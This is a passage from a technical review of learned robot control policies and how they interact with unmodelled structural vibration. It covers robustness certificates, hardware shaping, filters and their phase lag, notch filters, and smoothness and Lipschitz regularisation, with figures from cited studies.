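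*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds stability into the structure of the policy. An observer, a running model of the machine, predicts each reading, and the learned network responds only to the difference between the prediction and the reading. If the model is right, a stable network can't destabilise the loop, although the guarantee is weaker for some nonlinear machines with disturbances. To allow for a wrong model, the method also caps the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input.

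They tested this on a simulated cart-pole with a control rate of 50 Hz and a pole mass from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Their policies stayed stable over the whole range. An ordinary network added to the same base controller looked stable for the length of a training run, but with light poles it became unstable in longer runs.

The cap came from that range of masses, so it doesn't cover a vibration mode missing from the observer. Such a vibration would appear as a prediction error, and the network would respond to it. The frequency weights in the design give the network more gain at moderately high frequencies to help it correct the pole quickly. Those weights would have the wrong shape if the missing mode were in that range.

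Other certificates derive their bounds from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for all the dynamics that are consistent with a set of noisy measurements. These dynamics involve only the variables in the data, so the certificate covers the bending of a link only if the data include it. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) estimates the model's error from recorded runs and derives a limit on tracking error that holds with a chosen probability. The limit requires the errors in a new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. A new policy would break that condition if it excited a mode that the recorded runs had not.

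Some proofs cover other differences between the model and the machine. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) guarantees that the loop tolerates simultaneous changes in gain and phase, and *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) covers unknown delays and parameters within given intervals. These errors are common on robots, but a resonance that amplifies a signal fiftyfold far exceeds any ordinary gain margin.

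Learning a better model doesn't automatically help. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability with an explicit unmodeled term, provided that the term stays below a threshold. A larger network can shrink that term by fitting the machine more closely, but it can also be more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold.

Of these certificates, only the one for the flexible rod explicitly includes a structural vibration, and its evidence comes entirely from simulation.

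### Randomised simulators and shaped hardware

Domain randomisation also deals with a set of machines, but it only samples from the set and gives no proof about the rest. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) reported that policies in their first experiments with a hopping leg exploited the simulator's perfectly rigid dynamics by changing commands quickly, which made the real leg oscillate. They argued that randomising the parameters is not guaranteed to capture such effects, which fits the later results on the Franka arm, and that it can make training harder by generating machines unlike the real one.

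Bogdanovic and colleagues changed the reward instead. They penalised the squared distance between the policy's target for a joint and the joint's actual position one step later. The policy can then move as fast as the joint can follow without penalty, and is penalised only for targets the joint can't reach in one step. This discourages violent commands without requiring knowledge of the missing dynamics, but it guarantees no limit on the vibration that remains.

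An engineer can also add a flexible joint to the simulator and randomise its frequency. The set then includes machines with a flexible joint, but the average reward can easily hide the effect of a narrow resonance. Suppose the mode's frequency is uniformly distributed between 40 and 55 Hz and the policy's commands have a strong image at 47 Hz. The resonant peak is about 1 Hz wide, so it coincides with the image in only about one simulated machine in fifteen. A policy can do badly on those machines and still have a high average reward, but a proof for the whole set has to cover them.

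Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change the hardware to match the model. Their simulator treats each joint as a mass on a damped spring that pulls it towards the policy's target. On the robot, a 500 Hz controller in each motor driver makes the real joint move the same way. It calculates the torque that the simulated motion would need, corrects the remaining error by feedback, and estimates and cancels disturbances such as friction. Apart from disturbances, the joint's motion is

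y = (1 + ΔP/(1 + PK)) F r

where r is the policy's target, F the simulated response, P the real joint's response, K the feedback and ΔP the relative error in the driver's model of the motor. Strong feedback makes the error term small.

For a joint following a slow sine wave of 20°, the mean deviation from the simulated motion fell from 0.049 radians with the manufacturer's controller to 0.0018. For an arm tracing a figure of eight, the deviation fell from 37 mm to 1.3 mm. A walking policy also transferred to a humanoid without further tuning, although it had been trained with widely randomised joint gains.

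The sine wave was only 0.4 Hz, so the test does not show how the method handles fast dynamics. Yamamori and colleagues state that the method works only within the actuator's bandwidth and torque limits. The part that cancels disturbances has a cutoff of about 32 Hz on one type of motor and 1.6 Hz on the other, so it would do little against a 47 Hz vibration. The method also assumes a constant inertia at each joint, which is reasonable for their gear ratios of 99 and 502 but not for motors with little gearing.

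The simulated spring gives more protection at high frequencies. Its natural frequency is 2.8 Hz for one motor and 5.0 Hz for the other, and it does not overshoot. A joint that followed it exactly would therefore pass on only 0.3% of a 47 Hz image with the first motor and 1.1% with the second.

Shaping the hardware could also supply the bound that a certificate needs. The term ΔP/(1 + PK) is the relative error remaining between the shaped joint and the simulated one, and an engineer could measure it up to 100 Hz or more. The measurement would have to include the link as well as the motor, because a driver can keep the motor exactly on its reference while the link rings.

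## Filters and what their delay costs

The simulated spring that Yamamori and colleagues impose on their motors weakens fast commands as a side effect. A filter is designed to weaken them, and can also weaken fast vibration in the sensor readings. But a filter that weakens fast signals in real time also delays slower ones, including the motions the policy has to control.

### Three places for a filter

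An anti-aliasing filter between the sensor and the sampler weakens vibration above the Nyquist frequency before sampling can fold it into lower frequencies. On a robot that reads its encoders 1,000 times per second, the filter can be a few lines of software that process every reading before the policy takes every twentieth one.

A command filter smooths the policy's commands, one per decision, before they reach the hold. An anti-image filter smooths the hold's staircase output. It has to run much faster than the policy, so it belongs in the low-level controller or an analogue circuit.

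These filters can't replace one another. A simple low-pass filter with a 10 Hz cut-off, running 50 times per second on the policy's observations, receives the joint's 47 Hz vibration as a 3 Hz sway and passes 96% of that sway. A lower cut-off would remove more of the false sway, but it would also remove the same share of any real sway at 3 Hz.

On the command side, a 3 Hz command and its 47 Hz image come from the same sequence of numbers, so a filter that runs before the hold shrinks both by 4%. It has more effect on a command that flips at every decision, though with this cut-off it shrinks that command by only 44%. Command filters therefore reduce jitter but do little about the images of slow commands.

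After the hold, the command and its image are separate frequency components, so a fast filter with the same 10 Hz cut-off passes 96% of the 3 Hz command but only 21% of the image. If the command pushes the structure directly, the joint's vibration falls from 3.2 to about 0.7 times its static deflection.

A control lecture from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, shows the same remedy applied to a 0.8 Hz sine wave, which becomes smooth but is slightly delayed in phase. The example filters have cut-offs of 109 and 295 Hz in a system that takes about 65,000 samples per second. According to the lecture, the cut-off of such a simple filter must be far below the sampling rate. At the same ratios of cut-off to sampling rate, a 50 Hz policy would need a cut-off between 0.08 and 0.23 Hz, which is much too low for balancing.

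An option with less delay is to have the low-level controller move its target in a straight line from each command to the next over 20 ms. This is equivalent to averaging the staircase over one control interval. It adds 10 ms of delay and leaves only 6% of the 47 Hz image.

Averaging works on sensor readings too. Wiberg and colleagues averaged all of their forestry vehicle's readings since the last decision. On the example joint, this would also leave about 6% of the 47 Hz vibration, because 20 ms covers almost one full cycle and the average over a full cycle is zero. At 75 Hz, 21% would remain.

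Averaging suits velocity readings particularly well. A joint's average velocity over 20 ms is the change in its angle divided by 20 ms, so it is consistent with the angle readings even when they are aliased.

### The price in phase

A first-order low-pass filter turns an input x into an output y that follows

τ dy/dt + y = x

where τ is the filter's time constant. Its cut-off frequency is f_c = 1/(2πτ). At frequency f, it multiplies the signal by

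1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

and delays its phase by arctan(f/f_c). With a 10 Hz cut-off, τ is 16 ms. If the filter sees the true signal, it cuts a 47 Hz vibration to 21% and adds 27° of lag at 5 Hz.

A typical 50 Hz policy already has 54° of lag at 5 Hz from computing and holding its commands. The filter adds 27°, which brings the total to 81°. If the policy was trained without the filter, the added lag uses up nearly all of the 30° phase margin that is usual for rockets. A second filter of the same kind on the other side of the policy would add another 27°.

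In return, the filter makes gain stabilisation easier. To keep NASA's recommended margin, the policy, PD loop and motor together could return at most 0.5% of a 47 Hz vibration as a push without the filter, and 2.4% with it. The filter also delays the vibration by 78°, which changes the timing of the feedback. If the loop gain stays above 1, a vibration that the policy happened to damp without the filter could start to grow.

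Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, give the rule of thumb that the sampler and hold add a delay of about half a sampling interval and an anti-aliasing filter adds about one and a half. At a 50 Hz sampling rate, the filter adds about 30 ms. This is about twice the delay of the 10 Hz filter above, which still lets through 37% of a signal at 25 Hz.

The slides suggest accepting a total loss of 5° to 15° of phase margin. For a 50 Hz policy, that limits the loop's crossover frequency, roughly the fastest motion it can correct, to between 0.35 and 1 Hz. To correct motion at 5 Hz, the loop would have to run at 240 to 720 Hz. Many learned policies control faster motion than that limit at 50 Hz, so they have little phase margin left for a filter.

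Błachuta and Grygiel, in *Are anti-aliasing filters really necessary for sampled-data control?*, dispute that such filters are worth having. They calculated how steadily an optimal controller would hold a simple machine using a noisy sensor, with and without a filter. At sampling intervals from 0.05 to 1 second, the filters improved control marginally at best, while sampling faster helped much more.

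However, their controller had a model of the noise. When they left the noise out, which they call the classical approach, the controller performed badly and used large commands. A policy trained in a rigid simulator is in a similar position, since it cannot learn from training that some of the 3 Hz motion is false.

Their filters were also weak because they cut off at the Nyquist frequency. In one test the noise peaked at about 3.2 Hz and the Nyquist frequency was 2.5 Hz, so more than half of the peak got through. And the noise came from outside the loop, so the controller could not amplify it as a policy can amplify a structural vibration. Their advice to sample faster is still sound for a robot whose sensors allow it.

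### Notch filters and drifting modes

A notch filter removes a narrow band of frequencies and leaves the rest almost untouched. A common form is

(s² + 2ζ₁ω₀s + ω₀²) / (s² + 2ζ₂ω₀s + ω₀²)

where ω₀ is the centre of the notch in radians per second. At the centre, the filter multiplies the signal by ζ₁/ζ₂. A larger ζ₂ makes the notch wider.

The table compares two notches centred on 47 Hz with three low-pass filters. ζ₂ is 0.5 for the wide notch and 0.05 for the narrow one, and ζ₁ is a tenth of ζ₂ in both. The percentages are the share of a vibration that remains after filtering when the mode is at its nominal 47 Hz, when the arm's pose shifts it to 42 Hz, and when a load doubles the vibrating mass and lowers it to 33 Hz.

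| Filter | Left at 47 Hz | Left at 42 Hz | Left at 33 Hz | Lag at 5 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order low-pass, 10 Hz | 21% | 23% | 29% | 27° |
| Second-order low-pass (Butterworth), 20 Hz | 18% | 22% | 34% | 21° |
| Average over 20 ms | 6% | 18% | 42% | 18° |
| Wide notch | 10% | 24% | 58% | 6° |
| Narrow notch | 10% | 92% | 99% | 0.6° |

The wide notch is the best choice for moderate drift. It suppresses vibration as well as the 10 Hz low-pass filter for resonances down to about 42 Hz, and adds only a fifth as much lag. With a heavy load, it lets more than half of the vibration through, so the low-pass filters are safer. The narrow notch adds almost no lag but works only if the engineer knows the resonant frequency to within about 1 Hz, which is unrealistic for an arm whose resonance changes with its pose.

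Drift also changes the phase of the vibration that passes through the notch. The narrow notch delays a 45 Hz vibration by 42° but advances a 49 Hz one by 43°, and it filters both only weakly. If the mode drifts from one frequency to the other, the 85° phase change can turn feedback that damps the vibration into feedback that drives it. An engineer could adjust the notch for the arm's pose and load, but that requires measuring the mode in many configurations.

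A digital notch filter also needs a fast enough control loop. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *Discretization*, the standard conversion of an analogue filter to a digital one can be made exact at one chosen frequency, such as that of a critical notch, but only if that frequency is below the Nyquist frequency. A 50 Hz policy has a Nyquist frequency of 25 Hz, so it can't have a notch at 47 Hz. Its only alternative is a notch at 3 Hz, where the 47 Hz vibration appears after aliasing, but that would also filter out real sway.

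The correction matters even in a faster loop. Without it, a notch designed for 47 Hz ends up at 46.7 Hz in a 1,000 Hz loop and at 40.5 Hz in a 200 Hz loop. The 0.3 Hz error is harmless for a wide notch, but the 6.5 Hz error is comparable to the drift in the table.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

A filter is part of the system that the policy controls. The policy can learn to act early enough to make up for some of the filter's lag if training includes the filter, but not if an engineer adds it after training.

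After their first swing-up policy broke the cart's wheel, Xu and Tran put a first-order filter on the voltage, both in training and in the laboratory. At each 10 ms step it computes

y_{t+1} = y_t + (h/τ)(x_t − y_t)

where x is the policy's command, y the voltage that the motor receives, h the time step and τ = 0.3 seconds. The cut-off is 1/τ, or 3.3 radians per second, which is about 0.5 Hz.

At each step, the filter moves the voltage one thirtieth of the way to the command. Because the command must stay between -10 and 10 volts, no policy can change the voltage by more than 0.67 volts per step. In the run that broke the wheel, the voltage changed by about 8 volts per step. The first reversal in that run took 20 ms and would take almost 0.9 seconds with the filter.

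The filter is slow even compared with the motion the task requires. With the paper's dimensions, the hanging pendulum swings at about 0.75 Hz, where the filter reduces a command to 58% of its amplitude and delays it by 55°. The policy therefore has to command each push well in advance to pump energy into the swing.

The policy also has to do this without knowing the present voltage. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and speed, but not the filter's output, y. The motor could be receiving +5 volts or −5 volts when the policy makes the same observations, and the same command would have different effects in the two cases. Including y would remove this ambiguity and add only one number to the observations.

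Xu and Tran trained swing-up policies in seven set-ups, all with the filter, and tested them on the real cart. Only the policy trained with three randomised motor parameters worked. Another kept the pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without bringing it near upright. The filter alone is therefore not enough to make a policy transfer, and how much it contributed to the one success is unknown. There is better evidence that it protects the wheel, because the limit on voltage changes follows from the equation.

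Even the successful system typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum up and stable. In simulation, the swing-up policy brought it near upright in about two seconds. The simulation included the filter, so the filter's lag alone can't explain that difference.

Adding a filter afterwards can also work. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, trained policies that balance a 5-tonne loader on its two front wheels. The policy that drives the balancing machine ran on the hardware without a filter, but it behaved better when the team smoothed its commands with

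a_filt,t = 0.8 a_filt,t−1 + 0.2 a_t

At 50 decisions per second, which matches the machine's measurement rate, this filter has a cut-off of about 1.8 Hz and delays slow commands by 80 ms, which would be a long delay for a small robot.

The loader could probably tolerate the filter's delay because a heavy machine tips slowly and its policy had already learned to cope with slow hydraulics. Lorentz and colleagues trained the policy using a neural network model of the drive, fitted to recordings of the real machine. They also rewarded small, smooth commands, which left the filter less to remove. They tuned the factor of 0.8 by trial and error and give no figures for the improvement, so the example is encouraging but doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

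A filter can also act on the search for good commands instead of on the commands themselves. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) describes a planner that generates candidate action sequences by adding random noise to an average sequence. One variant passes the noise through a low-pass filter first, so every candidate varies smoothly around the average. This adds no delay to the robot's control loop, because the planner filters the noise for whole future sequences before it chooses among them. The filtering also addresses one suspected cause of jitter, random exploration that changes at every decision. The chosen commands still go through a hold, which produces spectral images even when the commands vary slowly.

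### Learned and zero-phase filters

LipsNet++ builds the filter into the policy network as a Fourier filter layer. A Fourier transform separates the observations into frequencies, and a trainable matrix sets how much of each one to keep, so the network learns which frequencies are useful and which to treat as noise. A second layer addresses the other cause of fluctuating actions by limiting how sharply the policy reacts. Song and colleagues tested the network in simulation and on a small driving robot, and reported smoother actions and better resistance to noise than earlier methods.

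A learned filter layer makes sense for sensor noise, which differs in frequency from most useful motion. It is less promising against aliasing, because it works on readings that the policy has already sampled. After training in a rigid simulator, the layer will have learned to keep 3 Hz signals, so it would also keep a vibration that aliases to 3 Hz.

*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) avoids the lag by using the filter only in training. Its zero-phase filter smooths each action by fitting a curve through the actions before and after it. Because the window is symmetric, the smoothed signal doesn't lag. A robot can't run this filter because it would need future actions, but a training program can apply it to recorded ones. A second network then learns to produce the smoothed action from the current observation alone, and only this network controls the robot.

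In a driving simulator with 10 decisions per second, the second network reduced measures of steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21 and measures of throttle jitter by a factor of 3 to 5, while the reward fell by 6.3%. A moving average that smoothed the steering equally well would have delayed it by about 0.84 seconds, whereas the network's median steering lag was zero. In a second simulator, with 50 decisions per second, steering jitter fell by a factor of 8 to 45 with no significant change in reward.

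These results are impressive, but they come only from simulation, and Shamass notes that the simulators include neither actuator noise nor sensor delay. Without a filter at run time, a jump in the observation from a noisy sensor can also make the commands jump. An aliased vibration is a different problem, because the network can respond to it with smooth commands at the wrong frequency.

### Slower reactions to disturbances

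*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* argues that filtering a policy's actions significantly weakens its response to disturbances and can hurt performance in dynamic motions. The severity depends largely on the filter's time constant. After a sudden change in the command, a 10 Hz filter delivers 63% of the change within 16 ms and 95% within 48 ms, which is comparable to the delay a 50 Hz policy already has. Xu and Tran's filter takes 0.3 and 0.9 seconds to reach the same percentages.

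Such a slow filter is unsuitable for balancing. On Xu and Tran's cart, a slight lean of the pendulum from upright more than doubles in 0.3 seconds if nothing corrects it. They filtered only the swing-up policy, and a separate, unfiltered policy took over to keep the pendulum balanced.

A filter without lag can still worsen performance by removing fast actions that the task requires. Shamass used a lag-free filter that normally smoothed the throttle over 7 decisions and the steering over 17. When he trained a version that smoothed both over 17, the share of trips that reached their destination fell from 81% to 55%, and the share that ended in a crash rose from 15% to 39%. He attributes this to the loss of sharp braking near other cars.

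Some of the harm may remain with the shorter throttle window. In all three training runs compared, the smoothed policy crashed more often than the original, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. Shamass treats this increase as real and advises checking crash rates before using the method.

When a policy outputs position targets, the low-level PD controller resists a push on the joint without waiting for the policy. Its spring term depends on the measured angle, so it responds at its next update, within a millisecond or so. A filter on the target delays only the policy's changes to that target. A filter between the hold and the PD loop is therefore a reasonable compromise, provided the loop is stiff enough to hold the robot until the policy reacts. If the policy commands torque directly, there is no PD loop to resist the push, so a filter on its commands delays the whole response.

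## Limiting how fast a policy can react

A filter smooths a policy's commands after the network produces them, but adds a delay. The alternative is to train the network to produce smooth commands. Researchers do this by limiting how much the command changes from one decision to the next, or by limiting the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in the observations changes the command.

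Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, relate these quantities by

da/dt = J (ds/dt + dε/dt)

where a is the command, J the policy's Jacobian, s the robot's true state and ε the error in the observations. Low sensitivity means a small J. It keeps the command steady while the robot moves slowly, but in a backflip the state changes so fast that the command can still change quickly. Conversely, a policy can send smooth commands in simulation and still react strongly to an error that never occurred there. A vibration that the simulator lacks acts on the policy as such an error.

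For resonance, limits on change over time therefore bear mainly on forced vibration, and limits on sensitivity on instability.

### Penalties on changes in the command

On legged robots, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every decision:

w‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

The weight w is hard to choose. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that a policy may do very little if the penalty is too heavy and may keep oscillating if it is too light.

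The policy also has to discover the benefit of smoothness by trial and error while training adds random offsets to its actions. In the humanoid experiments of *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, these offsets alone contribute about 0.56 to ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² at each decision, summed over 28 joints, whereas the unpenalised walking policy's own changes contribute only 0.0031. The policy can't reduce the random part, so the useful signal is weak.

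A penalty in the training loss avoids this, because the training program can apply it to the network's output before adding the random offset, and can calculate directly how each weight affects it. CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds two such terms:

L_T = D(π(s_t), π(s_{t+1})) and L_S = D(π(s_t), π(s̄_t))

Here π(s) is the policy's output in state s, D is the distance between two actions, and s̄_t is a random state close to s_t. The temporal loss L_T limits how much the action changes over time, and the spatial loss L_S limits how sensitive the action is to small differences in state.

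Penalising every change also penalises large, deliberate movements. Grad-CAPS (2024) therefore penalises the second difference,

‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖²

which is zero for a command that rises steadily, however steeply. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use a version called ASAP that divides the second difference by

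tanh(a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}) + c

before squaring, where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When a command flips back and forth, a_{t+1} equals a_{t−1}, so the divisor is almost zero and even a tiny flip is expensive.

ASAP also has a spatial loss. A second output of the network predicts the next action from the current state, and the loss penalises the difference between this prediction and the action that follows. This limits the policy's response to unexpected changes. The spatial loss does not penalise a fast oscillation that the network can predict, so the second-difference term has to suppress it.

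### Limits on sensitivity

If the random states in CAPS have a small spread σ, the average squared difference between the two actions is about σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. The spatial loss therefore estimates the policy's overall sensitivity from samples. L2C2 (2022) instead scales the spread to the distance between successive states and also smooths the network that estimates future reward in the same way. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) revises L2C2 and reports smoother, more energy-efficient walking on a quadruped.

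Other methods use the gradient itself. The Lipschitz-constrained policies of Chen and colleagues (2025) penalise the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the state. For a policy that adds normally distributed offsets with standard deviation σ to its mean action μ, the penalty is

‖Jᵀ(a − μ)‖² / σ⁴

Each sample measures the Jacobian only in the direction of the random offset. The action-Jacobian penalty adds ‖J‖² to the loss, which penalizes the Jacobian in every direction at once.

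All of these are averages over the states that the policy visits in training, so none guarantees low sensitivity elsewhere. Spectral normalisation does. It divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. If the functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant satisfies

L ≤ σ(W₁) σ(W₂) … σ(W_n)

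After normalisation every factor is 1, so a coefficient on the last layer can set the bound to any chosen value. The product can far exceed the network's true sensitivity, so the method may restrict the policy more than the bound suggests.

| Method | What it limits | Guaranteed in every state? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward penalty on action changes | Change over time | No |
| CAPS temporal loss | Change over time | No |
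| Grad-CAPS second difference | Change in the command's slope | No |
| CAPS and L2C2 spatial losses | Sensitivity | No |
| ASAP | Response to surprises and change in slope | No |
| Gradient and Jacobian penalties | Sensitivity | No |
| Spectral normalisation of all layers | Sensitivity | Yes |

### How much performance smoothing costs

Christmann and colleagues compared seven methods with an unmodified policy on eight simulated tasks, with nine training runs each. They recommend L2C2, either alone or combined with LipsNet, a network that adjusts its own local Lipschitz constant. They report that the combination made commands 26.8% smoother on average and reduced the reward by at most 2.8%.

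Those figures exclude two tasks on which results varied widely between methods. In one, landing a simulated spacecraft, the unmodified policy scored 170 and the combination scored −281. Christmann and colleagues suspect that the combination's policy converged on smooth behavior before it had learned to land.

Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training. Their method, CATS, uses only a temporal loss. They tested it on five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. CATS lowered a standard smoothness score, on which lower is smoother, by 63% on average. With one of the algorithms on a four-legged robot, raising the weight steadily gave a reward of 4,251, compared with 2,572 when the weight was fixed at its final value and 3,656 with no penalty.

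They also compared temporal and spatial penalties at equal levels of smoothness. Rewards were similar with moderate smoothing, but with strong smoothing the temporal penalty preserved much more of the reward. This is probably because a spatial penalty discourages reactions to every small change in the state, even when the task requires a reaction.

Where the penalty enters training also matters. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to imitate recorded human motion and analysed the frequencies in the commands over 4,319 clips. The table gives the share of the commands' power between 8 and 25 Hz and the success rate on a separate set of difficult motions.

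| Smoothness method | Power at 8–25 Hz | Success on difficult motions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties in the reward | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| None | 6.3% | 95.3% |
| CAPS temporal loss | 1.1% | 93.3% |
| Second-difference loss | 0.7% | 93.4% |

On all but ten of the clips, the share of power at high frequencies was higher without any penalty than with reward penalties, so the jitter did not come from a few hard motions. The second-difference loss gave smoother commands than the reward penalties on 3,441 clips, and it reversed nearly half of the drop in success that those penalties had caused. The temporal loss gave smoother commands than the reward penalties on only 584 clips, though its strength depends on the chosen weight.

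The evidence on gradient penalties conflicts. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies*, the gradient penalty of Chen and colleagues left 33.5% of the commands' energy above 10 Hz in a backflip, compared with 26.6% for a policy with no smoothing. A penalty of the same kind worked well on a real humanoid, as described below.

The comparison in the backflip study was probably unfair to the gradient penalty. The study gave it and the action-Jacobian penalty the same weight of 10, but by the paper's formula, the gradient penalty multiplies the Jacobian by offsets of about 0.1 radians, which makes it a hundredth as strong on average. Training also collected 2,500 samples per update, compared with 131,072 in the humanoid study, which is few for a penalty that measures one direction at a time.

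The action-Jacobian penalty has a practical drawback. With an ordinary network, each training iteration took about 1.5 times as long, and learning needed nearly twice as many iterations. The paper's remedy is a network that takes in only the reference motion and outputs a matrix K_t and an offset k_t. The command is then

a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + â_t

where â_t is the reference joint angle. The Jacobian is simply K_t, so the penalty costs almost nothing to compute. This network left 0.9% of the energy above 10 Hz in walking and 8.7% in the backflip.

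### Tests on real robots

The clearest hardware result comes from Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Their robot is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kg, and the policy commands the torque of 12 leg joints 250 times per second. They trained policies with no smoothing, with reward penalties, with a gradient penalty and with spectral normalisation, three times each.

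On the real robot, the policies without smoothing vibrated and failed to walk, while those with reward penalties walked with minor oscillations. The policies with either the gradient penalty or spectral normalisation walked without visible vibration. Training with spectral normalisation used about 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with 19 GB for the gradient penalty.

However, spectral normalisation tracked speed less accurately than the gradient penalty, with a squared error of 0.032 compared with 0.016 when the robot walked straight ahead. The results were also sensitive to the strength of the limit. Motion was noticeably jittery with a final coefficient of 1.0 and best at 0.2, but at 0.1 the policy failed to learn.

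Shin and colleagues attribute the vibration to torque changes too fast for the real actuators. This is plausible, but a structural mode could also be the cause. A policy running at 250 Hz can directly drive modes up to 125 Hz, and its commands reach the motors without passing through a PD loop. Shin and colleagues did not report the vibration's frequency.

The failure was hard to predict from their simulated measurements. Average joint acceleration in simulation was 0.219 without smoothing, for a policy that couldn't walk on the robot, and 0.203 with spectral normalisation, for one that could, a difference of only 7%. The average change in torque distinguished the two policies better, at 27.4 and 9.3 respectively. Even so, Shin and colleagues concluded that such measures could not reliably predict vibration and that they still had to test each policy on the robot.

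Ahn and colleagues tested CATS on a Franka arm without domain randomisation. The arm had to reach a target and stay within 10 cm of it for one second. The unsmoothed policy succeeded on 8% of the 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and CATS on 72%. The unsmoothed policy had succeeded every time in simulation, but on the real arm its oscillations were larger and carried the hand away from the target.

Smoothing clearly helped here, although the unsmoothed policy was a weak baseline because its reward contained no penalties. The evidence that CATS is better than CAPS is weaker. Each method was represented by only one policy, and CAPS succeeded at placing a cube in six of ten trials, while CATS succeeded in five. Smoothing also didn't make the arm accurate. With a 5 cm tolerance, CATS succeeded at 17% of the targets and CAPS at none.

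In Christmann and colleagues' tests on a real quadruped, the methods differed less than in simulation. All but one of the policies had trained with domain randomisation, which included sensor noise and already made the commands smoother. In two of the three tasks, several smoothing methods gave rougher commands than randomisation alone. The benefit of smoothing methods was clearer in unfamiliar situations. When someone lifted the robot or turned it over, unsmoothed policies produced bursts of fast oscillation, while with LipsNet and L2C2 combined, the robot stopped moving until it was upright again.

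### Why a smoothness score can miss a resonance

Most of these studies measure jitter from the commands. Christmann, Ahn and Kwak and their colleagues all use the score

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

where M_i is the amplitude of the command at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the control rate. Each component counts in proportion to its frequency, so a 25 Hz component contributes about eight times as much as a 3 Hz one of the same size. Other studies use the average squared change between commands or the share of power above some frequency.

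None of these measures depends on the frequencies of the robot's modes. The example joint has a mode at 47 Hz, and its 50 Hz policy pushes directly on the structure. A command that flips between +1 and −1 at every decision has an average squared change of 4, while a 3 Hz sine wave of amplitude 1 has one of 0.07. The sine wave is therefore 57 times smoother by this measure, and about 1,600 times smoother by the average squared second difference. Yet, as calculated earlier, it shakes the joint more, because the hold produces an image of it at 47 Hz.

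By the same figures, the penalties do little to discourage the harmful command. A policy under a second-difference penalty loses almost no reward by swaying at 3 Hz.

Smoothness penalties still help against some resonances. The flipping command would strongly excite a mode at 25 Hz, and a penalty on changes suppresses that command. The penalties protect modes near half the control rate and odd multiples of that frequency, where rapid switching has most of its energy. They do little for slow modes or for modes near the control rate itself.

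Slow modes are a concern for compliant robots. A soft arm with a mode at 3 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.1 amplifies a smooth 3 Hz command fivefold, with no image involved. Jiang and colleagues observed a slow sway in some of their humanoid's motions that persisted when they increased the weight of either loss. They similarly explain that a slow sway changes the command very little at each step. The sway would also fall below the band they count as jitter in their frequency analysis, which starts at 8 Hz.

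They suggest penalising particular frequencies instead, which would work if the mode's frequency is known and the task doesn't need it. For the example joint, the penalty would have to discourage commands at 3 Hz, but the robot also has to move at that frequency, so a fast filter after the hold is a better remedy.

A fast accelerometer on the link avoids these problems, because it registers the vibration whatever the command looks like.

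### Sensitivity limits and stability

A limit on sensitivity can do something that a smoothness score can't, because it caps the policy's gain and can therefore enter the small-gain condition. Let γ be the largest factor by which the joint's sampled response multiplies a command at any frequency, and L the policy's Lipschitz constant in the same units. If the policy uses only the current readings, the joint is stable on its own and

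L γ < 1

then no vibration can sustain itself. The condition holds for a nonlinear network and for any delay.

For the example joint, γ is about 3.3, so the static deflection that the policy's push would cause must be less than 0.3 times the deflection the policy reads. If the mode can drift down to 42 Hz as the arm moves, the limit falls to about 0.11. Velocity readings from a fast loop make the limit much lower still, as calculated earlier.

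One difficulty in applying this condition to a robot is that a network's Lipschitz constant is defined on its inputs and outputs, which are seldom in physical units. Suppose the software divides each joint angle by 0.1 radians before passing it to the network and multiplies the output by 100 newton metres. A constant of 0.2 then allows a gain of up to 200 newton metres per radian.

Many policies, including Shin and colleagues', also take their own previous action as input. If the network receives that action in the same units it produces, a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 limits the total gain from the sensors to 0.25, since each action can carry over at most a fifth of the last. With a constant of 1, the total gain has no limit, because the policy could keep all of its previous action and add to it at every step.

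L also has to be a guaranteed bound. A penalty that lowers average sensitivity during training doesn't provide one, and neither does the variant of spectral normalisation that Christmann and colleagues tested, because it normalises only the output layer and leaves the other layers unconstrained. That variant comes from Takase and colleagues (2022), who proposed spectral normalisation for stability certificates.

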